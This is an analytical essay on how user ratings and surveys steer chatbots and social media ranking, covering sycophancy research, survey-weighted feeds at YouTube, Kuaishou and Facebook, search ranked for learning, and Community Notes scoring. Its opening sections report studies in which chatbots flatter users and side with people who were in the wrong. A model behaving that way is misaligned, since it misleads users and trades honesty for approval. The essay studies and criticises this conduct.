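People seem to trust a flattering chatbot more, at least at first. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common flattery is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

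In the first of two experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read either an answer that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. On seven-point scales, people who got sycophantic answers rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.04 points in the first experiment and 1.04 in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points.

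Yet participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company using any of these measures would have concluded that the sycophantic version was better. Training on the ratings would probably have made the next version even more sycophantic.

The first experiment gives clearer evidence of misplaced trust, because the forum's verdict provides a standard for who was wrong. In the second, nobody heard the other side of the conflict, so some people may have been right to feel better about what they had done. Both experiments also measured intentions straight after a single conversation, and people might reconsider the next day or stop believing praise that never varies.

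Some users stop believing a chatbot's flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines posts and comments on Reddit's ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025. One person proposed deliberately weak business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Others asked the same question in different ways, or compared ChatGPT's answers with those of other chatbots, and lost trust when the answers changed to suit them. Because people who post about flattery have already noticed it, their posts don't show how many users never do. The study also found that people dealing with trauma or isolation sometimes wanted affirmation and felt that it helped them.

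People may also keep using a chatbot whose answers they doubt. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support and followed some of them through diaries and later interviews. Participants described the chatbot's validation as one-sided and worried about depending on it, but many continued because therapy was too expensive or they didn't want to burden their friends. They would look the same in a company's retention figures as people who trusted the chatbot's answers.

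### Summaries and shallower learning

Melumad and Yun found in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* that a chatbot's answer can be accurate and free of flattery and still leave people with shallower knowledge than a web search. In most of their experiments, people used either a chatbot or a web search to learn about a practical topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, Melumad explains in ScienceAlert.

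In one part of the research, participants wrote advice based on what they had learned, and 1,501 people rated it without knowing how the writer had researched it. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), the raters found advice from chatbot users less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice from web search users, and were less willing to follow it. This is better evidence than the participants' reports of their own knowledge, although the raters judged how good the advice seemed, not whether it would work in a vegetable garden.

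The participants also had little reason to learn thoroughly. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that they were paid the same however good their advice was, and that the early experiments asked them to imagine advising a friend. Later experiments found the same pattern for topics that participants personally cared about.

Melumad and Yun did not compare chatbots with different training, so their results can't be attributed to RLHF. But if people like being spared the work of finding and combining sources, they will rate finished summaries above answers that make them think. Users may also feel mentally engaged while learning less. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates using ChatGPT reported more mental engagement than before, but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods.

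Other research is more favourable. *The calculator analogy* reviews four meta-analyses from 2025, each of which combines the results of many studies. They generally link chatbot use in education with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. The paper also warns that the studies differ widely in their methods and that none has followed students for very long. The findings could be more favourable partly because a teacher can set tasks that require students to work with an answer, whereas someone looking up vegetable gardens at home can just read it.

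### Distinguishing flattery from tact

Many claims about sycophancy are based on tests without users. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the common ways of measuring sycophancy in papers from 2022 to 2024. Some tests add a description of an imaginary user and check whether the model's answer moves towards that person's presumed views. Others ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer to see whether the model changes it. None of the tests measured whether people would perceive the response as sycophantic. A model that abandons a correct answer may also be unreliable rather than sycophantic.

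Cheng and colleagues' experiments and the Reddit study partly answer this criticism. It still applies to much of the evidence on training, since Williams and colleagues simulated all their users, and El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people. Wen and colleagues' study is the main exception, because real people judged the outputs and the correct answers were known in advance.

A newer objection, made in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026), is that several tests count polite ways of disagreeing as signs of sycophancy. People who are good at disagreeing often acknowledge the other person's view, look for common ground and soften their claims, which psychologists call conversational receptiveness. Among answers telling people on the Reddit forum that they were in the wrong, the more receptive ones also scored higher for sycophancy, with a correlation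 of 0.64.

To test whether receptiveness was causing the higher scores, the researchers had an AI model rewrite the forum's top comments more receptively without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose substantially. The researchers then showed 200 people pairs of original and rewritten answers. On a seven-point quality scale, participants rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals, and those of AI answers 0.13 points higher. They also thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to the receptive versions. The overall pattern was the same among participants who agreed that the person was in the wrong, so participants didn't prefer the receptive versions just because they liked seeing someone excused.

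This objection is serious for tests that count warmth, praise or indirect language. It matters less for Cheng and colleagues' survey of 11 models, which counted only answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done. It applies more to their experiments, because the sycophantic chatbot may also have been more pleasant to talk to. But that chatbot was rated about half a point higher for quality, while receptiveness alone added 0.13 points to AI answers in Isley and colleagues' experiment. The two designs differ too much for a strict comparison, but the larger effect suggests that people were responding to more than tact.

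A company that trained its chatbot to score low on the flawed tests could end up with one that was curt and no more accurate. But Isley and colleagues found that simply telling a chatbot to be receptive can also make it defer more to the user. When they had the model settle on its own judgement first and then phrase it receptively, its answers became much more receptive without becoming more deferential. The participants could only guess whether the person asking would listen, and the experiment did not test whether anyone who received such an answer understood it better or changed their mind.

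## Ranking by what users say they want

A chatbot's thumbs-up button records the opinions only of people who choose to press it. A company can get a more representative picture by picking users at random and asking each about one item. These item-level surveys measure stated preference instead of behaviour. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues said they already used them.

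### From a few answers to a prediction for everyone

YouTube says it asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and then asks why they gave a low or a high rating. Most people never answer, so YouTube trains a model on the ratings it receives to predict how everyone else would respond. It checks the model by comparing its predictions with real answers kept out of the training data.

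The predicted answer then becomes another term in the ranking formula:

S = engagement terms + w × predicted chance of a good rating

YouTube doesn't publish its weights, and says the importance of each signal varies from person to person. For example, a share counts for little if it comes from someone who also shares videos they rate one or two stars. The company's current help page lists survey responses among its signals, and YouTube names long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the system's two goals.

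How a company combines ratings with other signals matters as much as the ratings themselves. Suppose a company ranked videos by how much of YouTube's "valued" watch time (on videos rated four or five stars) it expected from each view:

| Invented video | Average watch time | Chance of four or five stars | Expected valued watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation | 3 minutes | 90% | 2.7 minutes |
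| Muddled explanation | 10 minutes | 60% | 6.0 minutes |

The muddled video would still rank first, although viewers like it much less. Giving the predicted rating a large weight of its own would avoid this.

Survey answers are extremely scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views. Users click on fewer than 2% of those questions, which gives fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views.

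Ordinary clicks would overwhelm these survey answers if a model learned from both in the same way. Li and colleagues therefore train a small, separate part of the model on the answers, which the behavioural data can't overwrite. A further training step shifts the main ranking towards videos that users called satisfying. Li and colleagues report that the system improved satisfaction measures in live tests.

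Kuaishou shows the survey question only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video. This ensures that people have seen enough to judge, but it excludes anyone who gave up at once, perhaps because the opening had misled them. Li and colleagues also checked the answers against behaviour, and found that people who said they were satisfied engaged more with the video than they usually did. This is only mildly reassuring, because surveys are used precisely because behaviour can be a poor guide to satisfaction.

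### Errors in the predictions and in the answers

One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated at around 0.2 with people's actual answers, although some did better. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation in answers. By the selection formula r × k, the top 1% of posts by predicted answer would average 0.2 × 2.67 = 0.53 standard deviations above the mean for actual answers, which is better than about 70% of posts. That improvement is useful across millions of posts, but the predictions are a poor guide to what one person thinks of one post. Some of the error probably comes from the answers themselves, because the same person might give a video three stars one day and four the next.

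If survey answers had a correlation of 0.3 with comprehension, and the predictions were related to comprehension only through those answers, the predictions' correlation with comprehension would be 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The top 1% of posts would then average only 0.16 standard deviations above the mean for comprehension.

A model can also be more accurate for some users or subjects than for others. Platform staff gave cats and politics as an example, and said they might have to collect extra answers where a model did badly.

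Answers tend to bunch at the top of the scale. Several workshop participants said it was hard to get ratings other than four or five out of five. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, so it doesn't separate a fairly good post from an excellent one. In 2018 YouTube tried a scale with one unfavourable option, "not good", and four favourable ones that ran up to "absolutely outstanding". Bunching also weakens the four-star test for valued watch time, because a threshold that most videos pass removes only the worst.

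Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change the results. Participants had often found significant differences between asking whether a post made the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial decision, such as ranking certain political posts lower. The survey would then be weak evidence that users wanted that decision.

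### Tests at Facebook

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question when it ranked political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12%. The question wasn't about accuracy, so it seems that users found false posts less worthwhile on average, or that the model scored those posts lower because of something else they had in common. Some of the fall could also have happened because people saw fewer political posts overall. The result doesn't show whether people's beliefs changed.

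Facebook tried a related approach in 2022 using complaints. People use negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but clicking the X in the corner of a post is a fairly clear sign that someone doesn't want it. Facebook trained a model to predict this kind of "lightweight negative feedback" and used the prediction in ranking:

| Measure | Change compared with the usual ranking |
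|---|---|
| "Worth your time" | +3.3% |
| "Helps to understand political issues" | +3.9% |
| "Leads to useful political discussions" | +4.3% |
| Viral inflammatory content | 8–10% lower |

A calmer feed could make people feel better informed without teaching them more, so the second row may not reflect a gain in comprehension. The fall in inflammatory content is useful because it doesn't depend on users' opinions of their own understanding, and it suggests that the feed improved in at least one respect.

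More recently, Facebook has used surveys to find out what interests people. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model for its short videos, which the company says raised engagement, retention and satisfaction. Facebook asks randomly chosen users "How well does this video match your interests?", according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Social Media Today reports Meta's claim that its recommendations matched people's true interests 48.3% of the time before the surveys and more than 70% afterwards. Matching people's interests has little to do with informing them, since someone interested in nutrition may give top marks to a video that is wrong about vitamins.

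### Asking whether people will come back

Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but the workshop report found no clear public evidence of this. Meta has since published some evidence about the short term. For *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, and a similar number for each of two older questions. Unlike Kuaishou, they asked about randomly chosen videos, including ones the user had skipped.

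They then tested whether each question helped a model predict if someone would come back the next day. The model already had 28 days of the person's activity, along with what they had done that day:

| Information given to the model | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| "Worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
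| Match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. To use it in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict the answer, p, for any user and video. They add a fixed bonus to a video's score if p is above 0.76. If p is below 0.38, they subtract an amount that grows as p falls:

penalty = β × (0.38 − p)

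Scores in between don't change, because the predictions there are too uncertain. With an invented bonus of 0.10 and β at 0.5, this can reverse the order of three videos:

| Video | Original score | p | Adjustment | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.28 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 1.00 |

In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%. Users reported about 1.4% less content and marked 2.6% fewer items "not interested". Bakhshi and colleagues accept that a two-week test can't show a long-run benefit to users. Still, the results suggest that at this scale, a company can improve its feed slightly without losing visits.

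The comparison between questions is more worrying. Answers to the "worth your time" question, which has people judge what they got from a video, did not improve predictions of next-day visits. A company that chose survey questions by how well they predicted retention would drop this question and keep the one about coming back. Its survey would then be another proxy for retention, with the same weak and uncertain link to comprehension.

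### Working back from one trusted signal

In their 2021 study of Twitter notifications, Milli and colleagues inferred whether users valued a tweet without surveying them. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each user and tweet, and assumed that nobody who tapped "See less often" valued the tweet. They call an action they trust as evidence of value an anchor.

A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose that among people who open a tweet they don't value, 2% tap "See less often". Now take 1,000 people who opened a tweet and replied to it, of whom two also tapped the button. If two people are 2% of those who didn't value the tweet, there must be 100 such people. The other 900 valued it, so a reply implies a 90% chance of value. In general:

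chance a replier didn't value the tweet = share of repliers who tap ÷ share of people who don't value a tweet who tap

The 2% can't be observed directly, because nobody records who didn't value a tweet. Milli and colleagues estimated it using notifications that Twitter had sent at random, on the assumption that nobody valued any of those. They describe this step as a rough heuristic that needs care.

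The anchor also works only if people who dislike a tweet are equally likely to tap the button whether or not they have replied to it. But someone who replies in anger may be enjoying the argument and not want to see less of it. If only 1% of dissatisfied repliers tap the button, the two taps stand for 200 unhappy people instead of 100. The true chance of value is then 80%, so the model overrates replies, and a feed that used its estimates would show people too many posts that provoke them.

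The anchor can also be biased in the other direction. If people tap "See less often" on accurate reports that upset them, the model will score those reports as worthless. It will also lower its estimate of the value of any behaviour that often goes with them, such as reading for a long time.

Some mistakes in the model are easy to notice. When Milli and colleagues assumed that a user's actions were unrelated once value was taken into account, most of the estimated probabilities were negative. A biased anchor is harder to notice because the results can look sensible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the estimates with survey answers and studying why people press each button. The method could in principle estimate comprehension instead of value, but it would need an anchor that reveals whether a person has understood.

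Surveys can also help engineers decide which behaviour not to treat as a sign of interest. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864 about times when they had been unsure about a recommendation. Many described carrying on with something after realising that they didn't want it, which the paper calls tolerance. Typical signs include clicking on a product without buying it and watching a video only superficially. When a video platform stopped treating such behaviour as ordinary interest, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%. These surveys are a practical version of the small-sample surveys proposed in *The Inversion Problem*.

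### Feeds ranked by values

A platform can ask people which values matter to them instead of asking about single posts. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built such a system around the 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues used in their audit of X. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. If someone gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5, a post that scores 5 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 5 − 1 = 4 points.

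The language model's scores were slightly closer to the average human judgement than a typical rater's were. In the first experiment, 141 people each compared four pairs of feeds made from their own X posts. In each pair, one feed put posts expressing one of the person's strongly held values first, and the other kept X's order. People picked out the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Everyone who saw a feed ranked by concern for nature picked it out, but people did no better than chance with feeds ranked by not upsetting others.

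In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Feeds became harder to recognise as the mix of values people chose grew more complicated, though this effect levelled off. The new feeds put posts in an order almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Engagement ranking had therefore given these users something very different from what they asked for, even among posts that X had already selected for them.

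These experiments tested whether people could recognise their choices, not whether they learned more or were happier with the feed after a month. The list of values includes tolerance, tradition and wealth but not accuracy, so a false story about a kind stranger can score as highly for caring as a true one.

Stray and colleagues took a different approach in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. They chose rankings that experts expected to benefit society and then measured how users responded. Two of their five rankings significantly reduced hostility between parties when analysed separately:

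| Ranking | Hostility between parties (standard deviations) | Users' reported experience |
|---|---|---|
| More constructive posts, fewer insults and less outrage | −0.042 | No significant fall |
| Added news from credible outlets | −0.044 | −0.068 |

A company that relied on users' reports of their experience would probably have rejected the added-news ranking, even though it reduced hostility. Stray and colleagues suggest that the news may have upset people or replaced posts they valued.

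That ranking also had no significant effect on news knowledge, although news could make up 15% of the feed. It therefore looks unlikely that the combined result hid a large gain from this one ranking. But with 1,444 people in the group and 2,729 in the comparison group, the experiment could have missed a gain of less than about 0.1 standard deviations.

The ranking that favoured political posts likely to appeal to both parties used a language model, rather than a survey, to predict which posts those were. It had no significant effect on hostility by itself, and people spent less time on X. The estimated effects on hostility were in the same direction for all five rankings, so this one may have had a benefit too small for the experiment to detect.

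### User controls and the European rule

Controls let users tell a platform what they want to see without waiting for a survey. Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023) describes two buttons, "Show More" and "Show Less", that temporarily raise or lower the scores of a video and others like it. But most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few per cent of their users used any ranking control other than following accounts. On Twitter, between 1% and 10% of users had turned off the ranked feed.

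Low use of controls doesn't prove that people are content with what they get. In an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left the counts hidden when the company hid them by default. The default evidently affects what people choose, so neither figure is a good measure of what they want. One platform increased the use of controls as much as tenfold with methods such as prompting people and putting the controls where they could see them.

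The few people who use controls can help everyone else, because what they reject is often low in quality. But a 2019 study found that some Twitter users abused the controls by reporting posts to promote themselves or a cause, and some platforms now limit how much one person's reports count. Random surveys are harder to manipulate because users can't choose when to answer one.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling (using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests). In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make such a feed easy to choose on Facebook and Instagram in the Netherlands, and to stop switching people back to the profiled feed. The figures on hidden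 likes suggest that the second requirement matters a great deal, since few people will change a setting every time they open an app.

The rule restricts the use of personal data but doesn't restrict ranking by engagement. A list of the most-clicked posts nationwide could comply and still be full of clickbait. A chronological feed would also comply, but the experiments at Facebook and Instagram found no significant change in political knowledge when people switched to one.

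### What people can't report

When surveyed, people may describe the user they would like to be. Someone might say that a lecture on tax policy was worth their time and then spend the evening watching football. This isn't necessarily a fault in the survey, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model the reflective self's judgement is what the user really wants. A considered answer is therefore better evidence than a click. The answer misleads only if people say what sounds respectable and wouldn't want a feed based on it. Asking about a video they have just watched probably reduces this risk, compared with asking which subjects they care about.

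Users' preference for posts they agree with is a harder problem. When researchers rebuilt Twitter timelines from users' stated preferences, the timelines became less partisan mainly because they included fewer tweets from political opponents. Platforms can correct for this by favouring posts that people who usually disagree both approve of. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that engaged a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side. But people on both sides can share a mistaken belief, and their agreement would then make a false post look reliable.

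Surveys are least useful for detecting misunderstandings, because people don't know they have them. In Trexler's experiment, readers hardly noticed when an article had taught them less. Suppose 100 people read a post about a new parking charge, and 40 of them come away wrongly believing that Sundays are free. If 80% of the mistaken readers and 80% of the others say the post was helpful, a better version that cuts the number mistaken from 40 to 10 would still score 80%. Surveying a million people instead of 100 would measure that 80% more precisely, but it wouldn't show that the new version was better.

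## Measuring understanding and well-placed trust directly

Surveys miss misunderstandings, so measuring comprehension requires testing it, and measuring well-placed trust requires comparing what people believe with what is true. Few companies have tried either. X's Community Notes, which relies on approval from people who usually disagree with each other, has run at scale, as has a Twitter prompt to read articles before sharing them. A search engine optimised for learning has only been tested in a trial with 863 people. Most of the other designs exist only in small experiments or as proposals.

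### Search results chosen for what they teach

In their overview of search as learning, Yu and colleagues classed about half of 913 logged search sessions as attempts to learn something, and noted that little research had tried to rank results for that purpose. The main exception is a system by Rohail Syed and Kevyn Collins-Thompson, which Syed describes in detail in *Models and Algorithms for Understanding and Supporting Learning Goals in Information Retrieval* (2020).

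The system teaches vocabulary. For each topic it extracts ten key words from a page that covers the subject well, such as "arctic" and "permafrost" for tundra. It tests the user on those words, then estimates how many more times the user needs to meet each one. In the version used for the trial, the estimate simplifies to:

chance of knowing a word = n / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of times the person has met the word, including an allowance for what they already know. The first few encounters help most. Going from one to two raises the chance from 50% to 67%, while going from 12 to 13 raises it by about half a percentage point. The system subtracts a small amount (0.006) for the effort of each encounter, so its target is about 12 encounters.

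It then looks for pages that supply those encounters in as little text as possible. Ranking only by keyword density sometimes turned up research abstracts, which are full of the right terms but of little use to a beginner. So Syed and Collins-Thompson added a penalty for difficult words, based on the age at which people usually learn them.

In the trial, people took the vocabulary test, read assigned pages on one of ten topics, and took the same test again. One group read Google's top results. A second read pages the new system chose on the assumption that readers knew nothing, and a third read pages chosen to fit their first test results.

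| | Google | New system | New system, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words learned, out of ten | 1.72 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| Words learned per 1,000 words of text | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The personalised group learned about 15% more words than the Google group from less than a third as much text. Total reading time did not differ significantly between the groups, so a company that judged the results by dwell time would have missed the improvement.

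The gain in words learned is only just significant (p = 0.046). Only two topics individually showed a clear difference, and both were obscure ones, phrenology and phenology (the study of seasonal events in nature). Each version had about 29 readers per topic, but Syed calculates that detecting a typical difference would have taken 133.

Syed and Collins-Thompson (2018), in *Exploring Document Retrieval Features Associated with Improved Short- and Long-term Vocabulary Learning*, retested 36 of the participants about nine months later. The three groups retained similar amounts overall. The personalised group retained more of the harder words than the Google group, but this comparison is based on only 22 and 25 test records, respectively.

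The design also somewhat favours the system, because the system chose pages for the same words that were on the test. Someone can learn to define "permafrost" without being able to explain what happens when it thaws. A publisher who knew the formula could repeat the key words in simple sentences and rank well without explaining anything.

### Predicting which pages will teach

A search engine can't test everyone before every search, so it would need to predict what people will learn from a page. Syed and Collins-Thompson trained models to do this with data from the 283 people in the personalised group. Predictions based only on features of the pages correlated at 0.33 with the number of words people learned. Predictions based only on people's prior knowledge correlated at 0.37, and those based on both correlated at 0.46. Relevant pictures were associated with more learning, while pages with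 many images of every kind, including advertisements and navigation icons, were associated with less.

These patterns may not hold elsewhere. When Syed applied a similar model to other studies, its predictions held for data like its own but were reversed for a study with a substantially different design. A search engine using the model there would have promoted the pages people learned least from.

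Rokicki, Yu and Hienert (2022), in *Learning to Rank for Knowledge Gain*, tried to work out which pages deserved credit for what people had learned in a whole search session. They used records from 74 people who had researched thunder and lightning, and gave each page this score:

credit = (gain + 1) / (largest possible gain + 1) × page's share of reading time

If someone scores four out of ten before searching and seven afterwards, the first part is (3 + 1)/(6 + 1) = 0.57, so a page that took up 60% of the reading time gets a credit of 0.34.

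Rokicki and colleagues' best model ranked pages with more credit higher than Google had. But nobody read the re-ranked results, so the study can't show that they would teach more. The formula also has the same problem as dwell time, because a muddled page that takes longer to read gets more credit than a clear one. Rokicki and colleagues call the link to dwell time a "rough hypothesis".

### One question after a few articles

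A news feed could measure comprehension by asking readers a question about an article instead of guessing from reading time. Suppose it picks 0.5% of article views at random and shows one multiple-choice question, just before the article for half of these readers and just after it for the other half. The difference in the share of correct answers between the two groups estimates what the article taught. Without the group asked beforehand, the feed would reward articles that tell people what they already know.

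The invented articles below are both about a new parking charge:

| | Chance of a click | Correct before reading | Correct after reading | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the row over the charge | 0.30 | 60% | 65% | 0.05 |
| B: who has to pay, and when | 0.24 | 25% | 65% | 0.40 |

Readers of both articles do equally well afterwards, but only article B has taught them much. The company trains a model on thousands of such answers to predict the gain from a new article, and adds the prediction to its ranking formula:

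S = chance of a click + w × predicted gain

If the weight w is 0.1, article A still ranks first, by 0.305 to 0.280, but if w is 0.2, article B ranks first, by 0.320 to 0.310. The company sets w by judging how much clicking it would give up for a given amount of learning.

To check that the new formula works, the company would also need to compare the share of correct answers among users who have it with the share among users who don't. If about 60% of people normally answer correctly, a test needs roughly the numbers below to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a change. The last column assumes one answer per 10,000 views, slightly better than Kuaishou gets from its satisfaction survey.

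| Change in correct answers | Answers needed in each group | Views needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 380 | 3.8 million |
| 5 points | 1,500 | 15 million |
| 2 points | 9,400 | 94 million |
| 1 point | 38,000 | 380 million |

A large platform could manage this, but a local newspaper could not. The true numbers would be even higher, because answers about the same article tend to be similar.

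Asking questions can also change how people read. In another experiment, Syed found that people who got questions alongside a text spent longer reading it, even after subtracting the time spent answering. People with little prior knowledge benefited most in the long run. This effect is good for a textbook, but in a feed it would make the sample unrepresentative of ordinary readers, so the feed would have to keep its questions rare and unannounced.

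If the questions affected ranking, publishers would write for them. An author who noticed that most questions concerned dates and amounts could put those in bold and drop the explanation. The company could guard against this by keeping some kinds of question out of the model's training, such as ones that ask readers to apply a rule to a new case. If scores rose by ten points on the usual questions but only one point on the excluded kinds, authors would probably be writing for the usual questions.

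The correct answers must also come from a source other than the article. Otherwise an article that gave the wrong date for the parking charge would score well whenever readers believed it.

### Usage and test scores in education

Education companies can measure learning more easily, because schools already test their students. A trial that records both usage and test scores can show whether higher usage goes with higher scores.

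Google is trying to increase both engagement and learning. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* reports that Guided Learning, a feature of its Gemini chatbot, showed potential in a randomised trial to increase engagement and speed up learning. *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* describes a related project that uses AI to rewrite textbook material for individual students, to try to make it more engaging and more effective.

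Neither project requires anyone to decide from scratch what people should learn. The textbook project, for example, starts from material that the student's curriculum defines. News feeds have no curriculum, so a good result in a classroom is weak evidence that the same approach would work for them.

### Trust buttons and a prompt to read first

A like doesn't reveal whether the person believed the post. A platform could add "trust" and "distrust" buttons, which would tell authors whether readers found them reliable and give them a reason to care about it. The company could then check a sample of posts for accuracy and calculate:

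well-placed trust = share of reactions to true posts that are "trust" − share of reactions to false posts that are "trust"

Suppose that 70% of reactions to true posts and 60% of reactions to false ones are "trust", so the score is the difference, 10 points. If a redesign raises both figures by 15 points, people trust more but the score stays the same. The score would rise to 30 if the redesign instead lowered only the figure for false posts, to 40%, even though people would then trust less overall.

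"Trust" and "distrust" buttons would be easy to abuse. Partisans could press "distrust" on accurate posts from the other side, and an author could ask followers to press "trust". A platform that only counted the presses would reward whoever had the most loyal supporters.

Twitter took the simpler step of asking people whether they wanted to read an article before sharing it, if they had not already opened it. This changed the interface but not what the ranking formula optimised. People often share links without clicking on them, so the prompt addresses a real problem, but someone can satisfy it by opening the article and closing it at once. A platform using the prompt would still need another way to find out whether people had understood what they shared.

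### Approval from people who usually disagree

Giving more credit for approval from people with opposed views can reduce partisan abuse. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook has used "broad trust" scores, which reflect the diversity of the people engaging with a source. Facebook also found in 2022 that negative reactions from a varied group of users helped identify accounts posting low-quality material.

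X has published a much fuller version for Community Notes. Volunteers write notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the formula at the core of the system:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

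The software calculates all these numbers from the pattern of ratings. If two groups of people regularly disagree, it gives them viewpoint scores with opposite signs, without needing data on their politics. A note appears under the post if its quality score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

Suppose there are 100 raters of average leniency. Ninety have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have a viewpoint of −1, and the overall average rating is 0.3. Everyone in the first group finds note A helpful, but nobody in the second group does. Note B gets an average rating of 0.8 from each group.

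| | Average rating, all raters | Quality | Viewpoint | Prediction for +1 raters | Prediction for −1 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Note B | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |

Note A is more popular, but the formula attributes much of its support to the raters' shared viewpoint, so only note B has a high enough quality score to appear. The formula adjusts for leniency in a similar way. If a rater usually gives scores 0.3 above average, a rating of 1 from them is only 0.4 higher than expected, compared with 0.7 for an average rater.

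The table leaves out a penalty that holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. Its effect is roughly that of giving every note nine extra ratings that count for nothing:

quality score = quality without the penalty × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings. A note like B, with an unpenalised quality of 0.5, scores 0.26 after ten ratings and doesn't reach 0.40 until it has 36. The penalty prevents a few friends from getting a note published, but it also delays good notes.

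It can also disqualify a note when another person supports it. If the 37th rater likes the note by only 0.3 more than the formula predicts, the score falls from 0.400 to 0.398 and the note no longer qualifies.

### How fast notes appear, and how many

The notes that do appear seem to be good. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and other studies in which notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. People also trust notes more than bare misinformation warnings, largely because they explain what is wrong.

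However, X displays only about 9% of notes, and they appear on average 26 hours after the post. Meta, which now uses a similar system, has reported displaying 6%, and concluded that its version was too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

Other studies also found long delays, though the lengths differ. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that the first helpful note took more than 15.3 hours to appear on half of the posts that received one. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. It also found that 87.9% of the notes on these posts never got enough ratings for a verdict. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the proportion of notes rated helpful had been broadly falling since May 2024.

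The delay greatly reduces the benefit. Notes have historically appeared after roughly 80% of a post's engagement has happened, so a note that halves the remaining sharing prevents only about 10% of the total.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared when their status changed. This happened more often for posts about health and politics, where readers may need corrections most.

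Many of the missing notes have too few ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed all the main checks except the quality score. About a third of them would reach a score of 0.40 if they kept getting ratings like those they already had. But among those old enough to judge, 69% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the third day.

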